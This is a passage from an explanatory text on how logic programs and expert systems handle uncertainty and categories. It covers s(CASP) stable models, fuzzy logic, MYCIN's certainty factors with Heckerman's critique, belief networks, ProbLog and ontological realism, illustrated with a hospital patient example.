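Sometimes nobody knows whether a record is real. The reasoning system s(CASP), whose justifications for "no" answers came up earlier, can keep both possibilities open in one program:

```
real(ann)      ←  not invented(ann).
invented(ann)  ←  not real(ann).
```

Here "not" again means "no evidence". The two rules seem to go in a circle, but they have a precise meaning. A set of statements is a stable model if the rules derive exactly that set when we treat everything outside it as having no evidence. There are four sets to try:

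| Set we assume | What the rules then derive | Stable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither statement | Both statements | no |
| `real(ann)` | `real(ann)` | yes |
| `invented(ann)` | `invented(ann)` | yes |
| Both statements | Neither statement | no |

The program therefore has two consistent worlds. Suppose another rule alerts the pharmacy when the hospital should withhold a drug from a real patient. If a nurse asks whether to alert the pharmacy about Ann, s(CASP) can answer yes on the assumption that Ann is real. It reports only the part of a world that the answer needs, so if the nurse asks only whether to withhold the drug, the assumption doesn't appear.

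Tudor and colleagues give the example of Nemo, the animated fish. He is both a non-human animal, which can't talk, and a human-like cartoon character, which can. Classical logic derives a contradiction from this, but s(CASP) can represent a cartoon world in which he talks and a real one in which he doesn't. In their legal example, there is no evidence either way about whether a household counts as a "large family". The program reasons through both cases, so an official can see which conclusions depend on the missing evidence.

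Researchers who work on s(CASP), a competing system, argue that Cyc supports alternative worlds only partially, because it needs additional logic to relate its contexts. s(CASP) also needs a developer to write down which questions are open. Each independent yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds, and nothing in the program indicates which worlds are likely.

### How young is a six-year-old?

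R1 has a sharp limit, so a child is under eight until the day she turns eight. But a guideline might instead recommend caution with "young" patients. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed from his 1965 work on fuzzy sets, lets such a claim have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. A hospital could decide that a child is completely young up to the age of four, and that the value then falls steadily to 0 at twelve:

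```
young = (12 − age) ÷ 8        for ages from 4 to 12
```

Ann, who is six, is young to degree 0.75, and Bob, who is twelve, is young to degree 0. In the most common version of fuzzy logic, "and" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. If Ann is seriously ill to degree 0.6, then "Ann is young and seriously ill" has the value 0.6, which a reader can check by comparing 0.75 and 0.6.

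Under these rules, "Ann is young and not young" gets the lower of 0.75 and 0.25, which is 0.25, although classical logic counts it as false. That score is defensible for a borderline case, since people describe a child as young in one way and not in another. But a score above zero makes no sense for uncertainty about a precise fact. A doctor who doesn't know Ann's age should still be certain that she is not both under eight and over eight.

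Somebody also has to choose the ages four and twelve, and the nurse must still either give the drug or not. If the hospital withholds it above a degree of truth of 0.5, there is again a sharp limit, at age eight.

MYCIN's developers considered using fuzzy logic for vague words in its questions, such as "adequate" in a question about an earlier dose. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, their own account, says they thought it added unnecessary detail and suggests that a physician could simply answer "Yes (0.7)". That answer doesn't show whether the dose was nearly adequate or the physician was unsure.

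### MYCIN's certainty factors

The physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules often used phrases such as "lends credence to". The developers therefore gave most rules a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how far the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors X and Y, MYCIN combines them like this:

```
X + Y × (1 − X)

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8
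```

The first rule leaves a gap between 0.6 and certainty, and the second closes half of it. For a rule with several conditions, MYCIN took the lowest factor among them, as in fuzzy logic, and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. A physician could therefore recalculate any number from the numbers one level below it.

The numbers were harder to interpret because most of them combined probability with the harm a mistake could do. For example, the rule about burn patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because these bacteria often kill patients and resist common antibiotics. A high factor could mean that an infection was likely or that it would be dangerous to miss.

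The developers had also defined certainty factors in terms of probability, but Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found that the definition did not fit the way MYCIN combined them. Suppose a diagnosis has a probability of 0.4, one finding supports it with a factor of 0.7, and another counts against it with −0.5. Under the original definition, the order in which a physician considers the findings changes the result:

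```
Support first:     0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.82     then 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41
Objection first:   0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20           then 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76
```

MYCIN's formula for combining evidence gives the same result in whichever order the evidence is combined, so it can't have been calculating what the definition described. Heckerman looked for definitions that did fit the formula and found that they require pieces of evidence to be independent of one another, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. He thought evidence rarely met this condition in practice.

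Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* gives an example with another Mr Holmes, whose neighbours, Dr Watson and Mrs Gibbons, phone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. The two calls support "alarm" with certainty factors of 0.5 and 0.9, which combine to 0.95. A further rule infers a burglary from the alarm with a factor of 0.99, so the factor for a burglary is 0.94.

Then the radio reports an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Holmes should now be more confident that the alarm rang but less confident that there was a burglary. The rule can only make him more confident of a burglary, because it applies regardless of why he believes the alarm rang. A rule that counts earthquakes against burglaries would not solve the problem, since it would also lower his belief in a burglary when nobody had reported an alarm.

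A belief network handles this correctly. It is a diagram in which arrows typically run from causes to effects, with probabilities for each effect given its causes. Heckerman's probabilities for this network lead to the following results:

| What Holmes has heard | Probability that the alarm rang | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0.01% |
| Both phone calls | 17% | 0.16% |
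| Both calls and the earthquake report | 73% | 0.06% |

The table also shows how misleading 0.94 could be, because it measures a change in belief. In Heckerman's interpretation, it means that the odds of a burglary are multiplied by about 17. The odds were about 1 in 10,000 before the two calls, so a burglary is still very unlikely after them.

MYCIN nevertheless gave good advice. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded its certainty factors to coarser scales and reran the ten meningitis cases from its evaluation. With only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and their negatives, the recommended treatment did not change in any case. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, it changed in three. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes this partly to short chains of rules and partly to antibiotics that work against many organisms. Rounding might have more effect on a program that had to name the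 single most likely organism.

Edward Shortliffe, who had helped create certainty factors, later wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* with Heckerman, a critic of the method. The paper describes the method's limits and recommends belief networks as a promising replacement.

### Why probabilities make a trace harder to read

The value of a fuzzy sentence depends only on the values of its parts, but the probability of a sentence also depends on how its parts are related. Suppose Ann's record gives her age as 6 or 16 with equal probability. "Ann is six", "Ann is under eight" and "Ann is over fifteen" each have a probability of 0.5. "Ann is six and under eight" also has a probability of 0.5, but "Ann is six and over fifteen" has a probability of 0. The parts have the same probabilities in both cases, so a formula that uses only those probabilities cannot give both answers.

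The probabilities of two statements do limit the probability that both are true. In the earlier example of the doctor's dictation, the network gave 0.8 for "young child" and 0.95 for "tetracycline", so the probability of both is between 0.75 and 0.8. The program's answer of 0.76 assumed that the two were independent.

In a probabilistic logic program, developers write such assumptions into the facts. ProbLog, the language behind DeepProbLog, treats separate uncertain facts as independent. Suppose a wristband and a letter both give Ann's age as six:

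```
0.6 :: reliable(wristband).
0.5 :: reliable(letter).

young_child(ann) ← reliable(wristband).
young_child(ann) ← reliable(letter).
```

The probability is 0.3 that both sources are reliable, 0.3 that only the wristband is, 0.2 that only the letter is, and 0.2 that neither is. The conclusion follows in the first three cases, so its probability is 0.8. MYCIN's formula also gives 0.8.

Now suppose a clerk copied both ages from one admission form, which is reliable with probability 0.6:

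```
0.6 :: reliable(form).

young_child(ann) ← copied(wristband, form) ∧ reliable(form).
young_child(ann) ← copied(letter, form)    ∧ reliable(form).
```

There are still two derivations, each with a probability of 0.6, but they succeed or fail together, so the conclusion has a probability of 0.6. MYCIN's formula would combine them to 0.84, counting the form twice. Heckerman makes the same point about radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths at Chernobyl, which should count for less once we learn that they all came from one source.

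This makes a derivation harder to check. In Ann's original tree, a nurse can check each line by looking only at the lines directly below it. If two branches each have a probability of 0.6, she can't tell whether the line above them should be 0.6, 0.84 or something else until she knows whether the branches share an uncertain premise, which may be many levels down. A program can list the shared premises next to the answer, but in a long derivation she will probably have to trust its arithmetic.

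ProbLog also combines all the possible worlds into one number, whereas s(CASP) shows them separately. The single number is more useful for deciding whether to phone Ann's mother, while the separate worlds help in deciding what to ask her.

### Must categories describe reality?

Before a program can store any of these claims, someone has to choose its categories. Computer scientists call a formal system of categories and relations an ontology, and people who build ontologies disagree about whether the categories must correspond to things that exist.

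Barry Smith and Werner Ceusters argue that categories, at least in science, should stand for kinds of things in the world, as the best current science describes them, and not for concepts in people's minds. Their position, ontological realism, shaped the Basic Formal Ontology, which many biomedical databases use. If two hospitals try to describe the same diseases and their categories don't match, at least one of them has something to correct. But if each describes only how its own staff think, both can be right and their records may never fit together.

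Gary Merrill objected in 2010 that the philosophy contributes little. Developers can write clear definitions, follow current science and share their terms without deciding whether kinds exist independently of people. The philosophy also gives them no separate test for whether a category is real, so they still have to ask scientists.

The builders of DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, wanted instead to capture the categories behind ordinary language and common sense. They don't claim to have discovered the ultimate structure of the world. DOLCE can treat a statue and its clay as two things in the same place, because people talk about them differently. For example, people would say that squashing the statue destroys the statue but not the clay.

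Realism has a practical advantage for the invented Ann. A realist would classify her record as a document that describes no patient, which keeps her out of the ward's statistics. A realist could treat yellow bile similarly, by leaving out a category for an excess of the fluid and including one for the diagnoses that humoral physicians wrote down. Realism is harder to apply to a proposed disease that doctors still disagree about, because where it belongs in the ontology depends on whether it exists. Developers can postpone that decision by describing how doctors use the term, but hospitals may then collect years of records about a disease that doesn't exist.

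Either approach lets a logic program record whether a claim is fact, hypothesis or fiction, but the program can't determine which it is. That information has to come from outside, as Ann's age does. If an instructor forgets to mark her record as a training case, the engine will correctly derive that the hospital should withhold tetracycline from her, and a nurse may look for a child who doesn't exist.
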